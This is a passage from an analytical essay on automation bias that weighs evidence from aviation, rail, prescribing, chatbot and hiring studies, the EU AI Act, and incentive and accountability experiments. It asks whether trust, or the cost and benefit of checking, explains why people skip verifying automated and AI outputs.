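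Some writers on software no longer call this behaviour a bias. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes skimming a program change as a cost-benefit decision, and calls shallow review rational when the expected harm from a missed defect "feels remote". That phrase covers both Anna and Ben. A reviewer is like Anna if the harm feels remote because it is unlikely, and like Ben if it feels more remote than it is. In the second case, the decision is rational only given a mistaken belief.

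Safety investigators have a similar debate about complacency. In 1981, the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener asked in the title of a paper whether the term was useful for air safety. According to Aerossurance, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed in 2012 that investigators stop using the term and ask instead whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it correctly and accepted it. This distinction is close to the one between Ben and Anna, and it also applies to hazards that involve no automation.

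Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach in a report on track workers who had narrowly avoided being hit by trains. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in its records of such accidents and incidents since 2005, appearing in 75%. A label that common gives little guidance on how to prevent further accidents. When the investigators looked more closely at ten recent near misses, they judged that a better perception of the risk might have prevented five.

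After a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, in May 2015, the whole team agreed complacency had played a part. They had walked along the line earlier that day with trains running and come to no harm, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. It sounds as if they misjudged the danger. But stopping the trains would presumably have delayed their work, and they might have taken the same walk even if they had known the exact risk.

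## Does trust predict checking, and does changing trust change it?

If trust stops people from checking, those who trust a system more should check it less, and lowering a person's trust should make them check more. This pattern wouldn't prove that anyone's trust was excessive, since it is also reasonable to check a better system less. But if trust and checking are barely related, trust can't explain much of why some people check and others don't, whether that trust is excessive or not.

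### Trust and monitoring in flight simulators

Bagheri and Jamieson asked the 24 people in their eye-tracking experiment how much they trusted the automation. They reported in 2004 that poorer monitoring was not associated with higher trust. This is only weak evidence against the trust explanation, because they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. With 24 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.4 to be distinguished from chance.

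Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, seem to have found the opposite. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the automation became more reliable, they trusted it more and monitored it less well. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies. It adds that operators who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse monitors overall.

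However, the difference in reliability may have caused both changes. People may monitor a reliable system badly simply because there is so little to find. If reliability correlates at 0.6 with trust and at −0.6 with monitoring among people who work with different systems, trust and monitoring will correlate at 0.6 × −0.6 = −0.36 even if trust has no effect on monitoring. To rule this out, researchers have to compare people who trust the same system to different degrees.

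In Bailey's second study, participants also had a single automation failure to detect over three sessions. This resembles work with a very reliable system, but one hit or miss per person is a poor basis for ranking people by how well they monitor. Bailey found that the complexity of the monitoring task was one of the most important influences on performance.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied 17 active-duty military aviators, who could switch on automation for any of four simultaneous tasks. The automation was right 70% or 90% of the time. Aviators who generally trusted technology more also gave the automation higher trust ratings, but neither measure of trust predicted how much they used it (all *p* > 0.48). They were more likely to hand over tasks that kept changing, such as tracking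 a target, and more likely to follow a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect of trust. Also, an aviator who switches on automation may still watch it closely.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the literature on whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. Based on similar evidence, slides published by the National Academies recommend that researchers not use trust as a proxy for dependence just because it is easy to measure. This evidence bears on checking only indirectly, because people can depend on an output and still check it. Still, if trust only weakly predicts whether people depend on automation, we can't assume that it determines whether they check it.

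### Does trust carry the effect of reliability?

A mediation analysis tries to separate the effect of trust from the other effects of a more reliable system. Suppose raising a system's accuracy from 60% to 90% makes people agree with it 25 percentage points more often. If it also raises trust by two points on a scale, and each extra point of trust goes with 5 percentage points more agreement at a given level of accuracy, trust accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 of the 25 percentage points. The other 15 must come from something else.

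*The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* describes an experiment in which 44 people flew a simulated aircraft while a warning system that was right either 60% or 90% of the time advised them on a second task. Trust partly explained why people agreed more often with the more reliable system, but it didn't explain differences in how quickly they responded. Speed is probably more closely related to checking than agreement is, because someone who looks for other evidence before agreeing usually takes longer. The result suggests that trust affects whether people agree with advice, but gives no sign that it affects how carefully they examine it first.

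Mediation analysis also could not establish that trust caused agreement, even with a larger sample, because the experimenters set the system's reliability but not the participants' trust. Being tired or bad at the second task might have led a participant both to report more trust in the system and to agree with it more often.

Chancey and Handley propose in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* that trust can play this mediating role only if people face a salient choice and depending on the system involves some risk. If they are right, trust should matter most when someone stops to decide whether to accept a particular output, and less when a clerk is working through a thousand routine outputs and may not experience skipping each check as a choice.

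### What people say about trusting and checking

In 1993 Singh and colleagues published a questionnaire on complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Most of it concerns trust. One item asks whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that later researchers often found that scores on the questionnaire correlated with how well people performed or detected errors.

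Merritt and colleagues gave 475 online workers 12 of the 16 items from the 1993 questionnaire, along with several newer questionnaires. They then asked the workers to imagine being very busy and say how often they would monitor automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. Scores on the 1993 items were almost unrelated to the answers (*r* = −0.08, which could be chance). People with a stronger general tendency to trust machines said they would monitor slightly less (*r* = −0.15), but this tendency accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers. Expecting automation to perform almost perfectly was a better predictor (*r* = −0.25).

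These answers describe imagined behaviour, and it takes no effort to say you would watch a self-driving car constantly. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that people may monitor more in real, high-stakes situations. Most of their respondents had used only common, low-risk automation such as in-car navigation, so the results may not apply to pilots.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users about the checking they presumably do in everyday life. Two-thirds of them used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. The correlation between the two responses was 0.01.

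That figure depends heavily on five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" every time appears both very trusting and very careful, which raises the correlation. Without these five, it falls to −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04). Pyae treats this as the same null result, but the interval includes the −0.15 that Merritt and colleagues found, and a survey of this size would detect a true correlation of −0.15 less than half the time. The two surveys are therefore compatible, and both suggest a weak, probably negative relation.

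Pyae recruited an unpaid convenience sample from online technology communities. Seventy per cent were students, and most studied or worked in computing or engineering. Such people have often heard that chatbots make things up and that users should check their answers, so some may have reported more checking than they do, and Pyae had no record of their behaviour to compare. Pyae also measured trust and checking with only one question each, so both measurements are noisy.

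The open-ended answers suggest another reason for the weak correlation. Participants often doubted chatbots for specific reasons, most commonly mathematical errors and invented references. When Pyae asked which kinds of output they always verify, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Someone who trusts a chatbot to suggest cat names but not to solve an equation has no single level of trust to report. She may agree both that she trusts chatbots and that she checks their output, because she has different outputs in mind for each question.

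Pyae's explanation is that checking has become routine for these users, much like proofreading. One participant usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but still always checked its response. If checking is a routine, changes in trust may not affect it much. A habit of accepting outputs without checking could also survive a loss of trust.

Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026) reported that 96% of more than 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% of them neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. Complete trust can't explain why these developers skip checks, but excessive trust still could. For example, a developer who believes that 1% of the code is faulty does not fully trust it, but she trusts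 it too much if the true figure is 5%. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to unchecked code.

### Could poor measurement hide the link?

Someone who believes that trust governs checking can reply that researchers have measured trust badly. If questionnaires capture it with a lot of random error, even a strong relation will look weak. The size of this effect is easy to estimate when we know how consistently the questions in each scale rank people, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise):

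corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of scale 1 × consistency of scale 2)

The 1993 complacency questionnaire gives this defence some support. Singh and colleagues had divided it into four parts, and Merritt and colleagues found that three of these had a consistency of only 0.34 to 0.39. A null result from any of those three would be weak evidence about the attitude it was meant to measure. But consistency was 0.74 for the questionnaire as a whole and 0.82 for the questions about intended monitoring. The table applies the formula to the correlations that Merritt and colleagues report.

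| Attitude | Consistency | Observed correlation with intended monitoring | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency potential (1993 questionnaire) | 0.74 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| General tendency to trust machines | 0.89 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Expecting near-perfect performance | 0.69 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Seeing monitoring as unnecessary | 0.77 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

Random error explains very little of the weak result for general trust. Even after the correction, general trust accounts for about 3% of the variation in how often people say they would monitor. The stronger correlation in the last row shows that people's answers about monitoring were predictable, but it hardly explains them, because people who think watching automation is a waste of time say they would watch it less, whatever their reason for thinking so.

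Pyae did not report how consistent each single question was, and it can't be calculated from one survey. If half of the variation in each answer were noise, correcting for it would change the correlation from −0.12 to −0.24. For the corrected correlation to be a strong −0.5, about three-quarters of the variation in both answers would have to be noise. Single questions can be crude, but that much noise seems unlikely because these were simple statements about everyday behaviour.

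A better version of the defence is that researchers have consistently measured the wrong kind of trust. The belief that matters for a check is how likely this system is to be wrong about this output, which is very different from a general liking for machines. The third row of the table fits this idea, because expecting few errors predicts monitoring better than a general tendency to trust does. When Merritt and colleagues entered all the older questionnaires into one analysis, the expectation of near-perfect performance was the only clear predictor. But the corrected correlation of −0.33 leaves almost 90% of the variation unexplained, and the questions still concerned automation in general, so a more specific belief might predict monitoring better.

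None of these studies compared people's estimates of a system's error rate with the true rate, so we can't tell from them how far people's trust was mistaken. Even a perfect trust questionnaire would have this limitation, because it would measure only how much people trusted the system.

Weak correlations can also hide effects that work in opposite directions. A person who trusts a chatbot may check it less, but she may also use it for more important work and check more because she has more to lose from an error. Checking affects trust too. Someone who checks 200 outputs from a good system and finds two errors has reason to trust it, so careful users may end up among the most trusting. If these effects are about equally strong, the correlation across people will be close to zero even though trust reduces checking in each of them. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing people's trust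 and measuring whether their checking changes.

### Warnings and accuracy figures

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, describe an experiment in which everyone received a warning. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to repair it. The students had first trained for about four hours to diagnose the same faults by hand, and had to pass a test. They could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random.

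The experimenters told the students beforehand that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis. The students still rated their trust in it fairly highly. Those who had not yet seen the aid fail opened 92% of the information needed for a complete check. So high trust and frequent checking occurred together, as they did among Pyae's chatbot users.

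Checking took the same effort for everyone, but every student heard the warning, so we can't tell how much it changed belief or behaviour. We also can't assume that it worked by lowering trust, because "always cross-check" is an instruction as well as information. The students, who were paid €70 to take part, may have followed it because the experimenters asked them to. Employees could likewise check because their manager says she expects it, without changing their own opinion of the system.

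People can also still expect an aid to be very reliable after a warning. Dzindolet and colleagues told students that their aid was not perfect, but the students still expected it, on average, to be right 93% of the time. An aid that is "not perfect" could be wrong 20% of the time or 0.001% of the time, so the warning gives people almost no basis for judging whether checking is worthwhile.

Experiments that tell people how accurate an aid is have produced mixed results. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students that an aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, the figure did not affect how likely they were to follow the aid when it was wrong. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters spent longer on each application when told the AI was 75% accurate than when told it was 85% accurate. Both groups had the same applications and bonuses, so the effort of checking and the reward for accuracy were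 the same. But the two AIs also gave different advice, so the stated accuracy may not have caused the difference.

Neither experiment shows that the accuracy figure changed what people believed. Someone can read that an AI is right 75% of the time and conclude that it will do better on the cases they understand, or that the company is understating its accuracy. A cleaner test would give everyone the same system, tell only half of them its true error rate, and record both what they estimate the error rate to be and when they check the system's answers.

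In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that more information helps only if people can use it to distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones, understand a system's limits, compare its judgement with a person's, or recognise when to challenge it. An overall accuracy figure serves some of these purposes but doesn't help people decide which output to challenge. If a system is right 98% of the time, its user can expect about 20 errors in the next 1,000 outputs but can't tell from that figure which outputs will be wrong.

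A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely each output is to be correct. If the estimates are accurate, people can check the doubtful outputs and skip the rest. But the display changes the effort of finding errors as well as trust. Finding 20 errors among 100 flagged outputs takes much less effort than finding them among 1,000, so even people who already knew the overall error rate would check differently. An increase in checking after a company adds such a display therefore doesn't show that people had trusted the system too much.

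People also have to read the explanations that designers provide. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 128 people moved a ship around a screen to find out which of six other ships was following or hunting it. An imperfect aid highlighted the likeliest suspect, and half the participants also saw a statement explaining why. The aid improved accuracy, but the explanation made little difference to any aspect of performance. Patton and colleagues note that explanations generally help people match their trust to a system's reliability but don't always improve performance. They suggest that people may ignore an explanation when the task is already demanding, because reading it competes with looking at the data.

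### Letting people see the system fail

Experiencing failures seems to change behaviour more clearly than a warning does. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used an earlier version of the spacecraft task, with 24 participants, to test training in which the aid sometimes gave wrong diagnoses. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, operators who had experienced failures during training were less complacent when they later used the aid. Bahner and colleagues measured complacency by how much of the necessary information people opened before accepting a diagnosis, so their result covers checking as well as errors. They concluded that the training reduced the risk but might not remove it.

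Reichenbach and colleagues then looked at trust and checking together. The aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong in half of their groups and right in the other half. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, to test whether people would follow it.

Trust changed as expected in the groups that received 20 correct diagnoses. Among students who saw no early failure, it rose over the first three half-hour blocks. Among those who saw one, it fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but stayed below the other group's level. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more throughout the session, opening 97.4% of the necessary information compared with 92.0% in the other group. But within each group, checking did not change significantly from block to block, although trust was rising.

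An event that lowered trust also increased checking, but gradual gains in trust over two hours did not visibly reduce checking. The students may have had little room to change, since they were already opening more than 90% of the information. The warning and the long training may have set a standard of checking that two hours of success couldn't change. Or the failure may have affected checking for reasons other than trust.

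The failure certainly taught the students more than how often the aid was wrong. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis learned how unpleasant an error was, because the alarm stayed red and they had to go on controlling the system by hand. Those who caught it learned that checking worked and what a wrong diagnosis looked like. In the rule for checking, the failure could therefore have raised the believed error rate, the loss from an error and the chance of finding one at once. The effort of clicking is the only part of the calculation that we can assume stayed the same.

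The change in belief was also reasonable. Suppose a student starts by expecting one wrong diagnosis in 20 and gives that guess as much weight as 20 actual observations. If the next diagnosis is wrong, her estimate rises to 2 in 21, or 9.5%. If the 20 after that are correct, it falls to 2 in 41, or 4.9%. A student who saw the same 20 correct diagnoses but no failure would estimate 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The first student should trust the aid less and check it more, because it has been less accurate for her. Her extra checking doesn't show that the second student trusts the aid too much.

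The effect on errors was larger than the effect on checking. Nine of the 44 students without an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one. Almost all of this difference came from the students tested after only five correct diagnoses. Six of the 22 without an early failure followed the wrong advice, compared with none of the 22 who had seen one. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were three and two. The benefit of an early failure may therefore wear off within a single session, but the groups are too small to prove this.

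Trainers usually have to make an aid's failures more frequent than they are at work. If an aid errs once in 1,000 cases, trainees could practise for weeks without seeing an error. Showing them one wrong diagnosis in ten may get them to check more by making them overestimate the error rate. This would work on people who had underestimated the rate, but also on those who had estimated it correctly and skipped checks because the expected gain was too small. Increased checking after the training is therefore not evidence of excessive trust before it. Once trainees are back at work, a long run of correct outputs will start to lower their estimate again.

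### A legal duty to make people aware

The European Union's AI Act includes a remedy aimed at people's attitudes. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias. The rule was due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

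A recruiter may know that people tend to accept an AI's rankings too readily and still believe that her own AI is almost always right. Reminding her of automation bias could correct excessive trust if it prompts her to find out how often the AI errs. If she already knows the error rate, the reminder gives her no new reason to check, because her caseload and her loss from a missed error stay the same. The students in the spacecraft experiment were explicitly told to check every diagnosis, which is more specific than the message Article 14 requires, yet nine of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure still followed a wrong diagnosis.

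Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a related criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that the Act focuses on providers and so deals inadequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. The organisation that uses a system usually decides how many cases each reviewer must handle and what happens to slow reviewers, and the provider has little control over either. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty to enable awareness of automation bias, since it is hard to establish whether a reviewer was aware of it when she accepted an output. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on it.

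Article 14 does require checking in one area. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule applies whatever those two people believe about the system's accuracy. It can force them to perform a check, but each still decides how closely to look and may expect the other to catch a mistake.

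## What happens when the cost or the benefit of checking changes

Experimenters can change how much effort checking takes, or how much a person gains from it, without changing the automated system. If people then check more or less often, something besides their opinion of the system must affect whether they check. The simplest change is to remove other tasks that compete for their attention.

### Removing or adding other work

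Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated with an eye tracker. The study had forty participants across two experiments. In one, participants steered, managed the fuel and watched for malfunctions that the automation usually corrected. The automation's reliability stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. Participants detected 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When monitoring was the only task, they detected nearly all the failures, regardless of the automation's reliability.

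The rule for checking predicts the single-task result. A person with nothing else to do gives up almost nothing by looking at a gauge, so looking is worthwhile even if failures are very rare. But someone who trusts the automation too much would also keep looking, unless she thinks it infallible, because she has nothing better to look at. The result therefore shows that trust alone doesn't stop people monitoring, but not that the people who missed failures while steering had judged the automation correctly.

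Limited attention may also explain why the people who were steering missed failures. To test this, an experimenter could keep all three tasks on the screen and pay less for good steering. If people then looked at the gauges more, they must have been choosing how to divide their attention.

The amount of other work can't explain the gap between 33% and 82%, because it was the same for both groups. The average quality of the automation can't explain it either. Some of the people with constant reliability had automation that was always poor. If they made up half of that group, they detected at most 66% of failures, because the group averaged 33% and the other half can't have detected fewer than none. That is still below the 82% for people whose automation was good half the time, although the people with poor automation had more failures to find.

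Someone who only multiplied the error rate by the loss would have watched the poor automation most closely. People didn't, possibly because they learn more from each look at a system whose quality keeps changing, a benefit that this rule leaves out. The changes may also have drawn their attention to the gauges. Or people may have distrusted the variable automation because it was inconsistent, in which case trust would explain part of the gap.

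Extra demands don't always lead to more errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns prescribers about medication errors. Participants overlooked errors that the software had not flagged, and acted on warnings that were wrong. The researchers expected complex cases and interruptions to make both mistakes more common, but neither had any effect.

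This null result may have occurred because the extra demands didn't change whether a check was worth the effort. In the flight simulation, a gauge that the automation failed to correct usually reset itself within seconds, so a person busy steering lost her chance to notice. A prescription presumably stays on the screen until the prescriber returns to it, so an interruption delays the check without making it much more laborious. A complex case takes longer to check, but it may also contain more opportunities for error. If the check takes twice as long and an error is twice as likely, both sides of *e* × *d* × *L* > *c* double and the decision stays the same.

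These are guesses made after the fact, and if every null result were explained away like this, no result could count against the theory. But these guesses can be tested. If the first is right, interruptions should increase errors when the prescriber has only a few seconds for each order.

### Easier checks and larger rewards

Earlier studies had found that explanations do not reduce overreliance on AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because reading an explanation had not saved people enough effort. In their experiments, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the task was, whether the AI explained its answer, how easy the explanation was to understand, and how much participants earned for a correct answer.

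Suppose a check is worth $0.50 to someone on average. In an easy maze, she can trace the route herself for $0.20 of effort, so she checks with or without an explanation. In a hard maze, tracing the route would cost her $2 of effort, so she accepts the AI's answer. She starts checking if a clear explanation lowers that cost to $0.30, but not if a confusing one lowers it only to $0.90.

The results followed this pattern. On harder tasks, people used the explanations and overrelied on the AI less than people who saw only its answer. They used the explanations less and overrelied more when the explanations were harder to understand. A monetary bonus for completing the task properly also reduced overreliance.

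Of these changes, the bonus is the least likely to have worked by changing people's trust in the AI, because it gave them no information about the AI's accuracy. An explanation can change how easily a person can check an AI, but a clumsy one may also make the AI look incompetent. A harder maze also changes how likely she is to find an error if she looks. Some participants may have wondered why the researchers were offering extra money, but it is simpler to suppose that they tried harder because a right answer was worth more to them.

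Vasconcelos and colleagues also estimated how much people valued the AI's help, adapting a method that Westbrook and colleagues developed to put a monetary value on mental effort. Participants gave up money to have an AI for a harder task, or one whose explanations were easier to understand. This partly answers the objection that an economist can explain any skipped check by assuming whatever amount of effort would justify skipping it, since the value of the AI's help was estimated from a separate choice. But the estimate doesn't isolate the value of saved effort, because people might also pay for an AI if they expect to get more answers right with it.

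Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". Their experiments support that, but Ben, who underestimated his system's error rate, would also check if the reward were large enough or checking were easy enough. The results therefore don't show that participants judged the AI correctly.

### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tested the bonus they derived from their model for people who solve a task themselves. They recruited 180 people in the United States and gave them five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels. They could accept the answer or solve the task themselves on a second screen, which did not show the AI's answer.

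The researchers picked ten photographs where people usually did better than the AI, ten where the AI did better, and ten where they did about equally well. They expected people and the AI, each working alone, to be right about half the time. One group of 60 earned a flat reward for each correct answer. A second group earned a smaller reward plus a bonus for each photograph they solved correctly themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

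| | No bonus | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving correctly | none | 3p | 6p if the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted where the AI did better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accepted where people did better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
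| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Someone who would be right half the time whether solving or accepting earned an average of 3p per photograph by solving, with or without the uniform bonus. Accepting earned 3p without the bonus but only 1.5p with it. The bonus therefore worked by making acceptance less profitable.

The researchers had meant the time limit to offset this. They expected each photograph to take 20 seconds to solve, so a person who solved everything would complete 15 and earn 45p, the same as a person who accepted all 30 answers. But people with the uniform bonus completed nearly 27 photographs while solving most of them. At that speed, solving everything would earn about 81p, which gave people a strong financial reason to stop accepting answers.

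The drop in reliance was probably smaller than the headline figures indicate. Holstein and colleagues gave more statistical weight to participants who behaved consistently, and the most to those who always or never accepted the AI's answer. A few people who never accepted it could therefore lower the average a lot. This would explain why the overall figure for the uniform bonus, 13.0%, is below the figure for each of the three kinds of photograph. Each kind made up a third of the set, so a simple average of the three is a better estimate. That average is about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the uniform bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

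The reported significance tests have a related problem. A *t* value compares the size of a difference with the variation expected by chance. Holstein and colleagues report a *t* value of −133 for the uniform bonus's effect on reliance, but the standardised difference they report, with 60 people per group, would give a value of about −9. Even at −9, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop.

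The correction changes the conclusion about accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report *t* values of −6.0 for the uniform bonus and 5.0 for the targeted one, and call both differences significant. The standardised differences imply values of about −0.5 and 0.5, which chance could easily produce. With a difference that small, a *t* value of −6.0 would need roughly 7,000 people per group. The analysis may have treated each participant's statistical weight as a number of participants. So the experiment gives good evidence that the bonuses reduced reliance, but little evidence that they changed overall accuracy.

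Even if the targeted bonus made people slightly more accurate, it may not have made them more productive. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the uniform bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus also increased the mental load people reported. An employer with a long queue of photographs might prefer the uniform bonus or no bonus.

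Holstein and colleagues did not report a measure of trust, but they showed every group the AI's confidence, so the groups had the same information about how reliable each answer was. This makes it unlikely that people with the uniform bonus relied less on the AI because they had learned more about its faults. Some may still have taken the bonus as a hint that the AI's answers were poor.

The targeted bonus is harder to interpret because it was offered on the photographs where the AI was least confident. People in that group accepted 10.1% of answers when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it wasn't. Holstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the bonus, but people have good reason to reject an unconfident answer even without being paid. The group with no bonus already accepted far fewer answers on the photographs where people did better. The notice of a bonus may also have served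 as a second warning that the AI was unsure. An experimenter could separate the effect of the money from the effect of the warning by offering the bonus on a random half of the photographs at each level of confidence.

The experiment also didn't measure checking directly. Participants saw the photograph and the AI's answer together, so a participant could compare them, decide the answer was right and accept it, and the software would record reliance even though she had checked. A participant could also choose to solve a photograph, then enter the AI's answer from memory on the next screen without examining the photograph.

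Some participants apparently chose to solve a photograph and then copied the AI's answer. Participants chose to solve and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45.4% with the uniform bonus, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 17.3% with none. These figures overstate the copying, because people who solve more photographs will match the AI more often even if they never copy it. But on the photographs where the AI did better, people with the uniform bonus accepted its answer much less often than people without a bonus and were still right slightly more often (84% against 81%), so they were probably still using many of its answers.

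Holstein and colleagues describe this as gaming. In comments after the task, participants said they had chosen to solve photographs purely for the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. But a person who looks at the photograph, sees that the AI is right and then claims the bonus has made the check an employer would want, although the employer wastes money paying her to enter the answer again. The record of her choices doesn't distinguish her from someone who copies the AI's answer without looking at the photograph.

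### Making people answer for their decisions

Employers can also give people more to lose from a mistake by making them accountable, so that they expect to justify their decisions to someone. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites earlier research in which accountability reduced some biases and led people to think in more complex ways. Wilkins also cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

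*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit from accountability. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

This is roughly what the rule for checking predicts. The worse aid was wrong 40% of the time and the better one 20%, so checking the worse aid was twice as likely to reveal an error. Making errors more unpleasant therefore adds twice as much to the benefit of checking the worse aid as to the benefit of checking the better one. But each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so a few careful people could have produced the result. Accountability may also have changed what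 students believed about the aid, because someone who expects to defend her decisions may watch it more closely and discover how often it is wrong.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and varied how accountable the pilots were. Changing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers later reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

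This may mean that accountability matters only when people feel it, and that experimental instructions can't create that feeling in experienced pilots. Their training and careers had presumably taught them to answer for their decisions long before the experiment. Students start with much less to lose, so the same instruction can make a bigger difference to them. But feeling accountable is only correlated with checking. Conscientiousness may cause both, or pilots who have just double-checked everything may describe themselves as accountable because they did so.

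In a third experiment, reported in *Check the box!*, 93 people chose among job applicants with the help of a computer system. One group received general instructions, another received a warning that the system could make errors, and a third received a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Under the rule, the warning should raise people's estimate of the system's error rate, and the reminder should raise their loss from a mistake. The researchers recorded how long people spent on the applicants' information and how often they clicked.

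The table adds up the three levels of information in the first task.

| | General instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 42 | 58 | 48 |
| Time | 310 seconds | 231 seconds | 286 seconds |

People who had read the warning clicked more but spent less time, so they may have opened more pages and read each one less carefully. People who had read the reminder behaved much like those with general instructions. Responsibility could still have an effect, because individuals varied too much to rule one out. For example, on the more detailed second-level pages, the reminder group made about two more clicks on average, but the data are compatible with anything from seven fewer to eleven more.

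The reminder may also have been too weak to test the idea. Telling someone that she is responsible increases her loss from an error only if she then expects to face consequences for it or cares more about the applicants. A recruiter who must explain each rejection to her manager has more to lose from an error than a volunteer who has only read a sentence about responsibility.

### Orders, prompts and a second person

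An employer can also order people to check. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that tried this with 144 students. They flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that announced when they had to press a button, for example because a gauge had entered a red zone. Forty-eight flew alone and the rest in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

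Skitka gave some student crews the usual training, which taught them that they could verify the aid's instructions, and told other crews that they must. Half of all the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the order nor the on-screen prompt significantly reduced errors. Crews with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews ordered to verify. With 32 crews in each group, the true effect of the order could be anything from a slight increase in errors to about 1.5 fewer errors per crew.

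The order and the prompt didn't make checking easier or tell students how often the aid was wrong, and Skitka describes no penalty for ignoring either one. Students would have had no new reason to check, whether they were skipping checks rationally or trusting the aid too much, so this null result fits both explanations.

In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, by contrast, students given a similar instruction checked almost everything, though their long training may have mattered more than the instruction. Skitka's students also had to keep a target centred with a joystick throughout, so looking at a gauge took attention away from steering.

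Adding a second person didn't reduce errors either. The co-pilots had multiplication problems to work on, so they were busy too. A partner also reduces the gain from checking. If the clerk expects a colleague to catch half the errors she misses, a check that would save her $0.80 saves her only $0.40. Two people who each reason this way may together check little more than one person would alone. Psychologists call a similar effect social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka notes that it also occurs in tasks that involve watching for signals.

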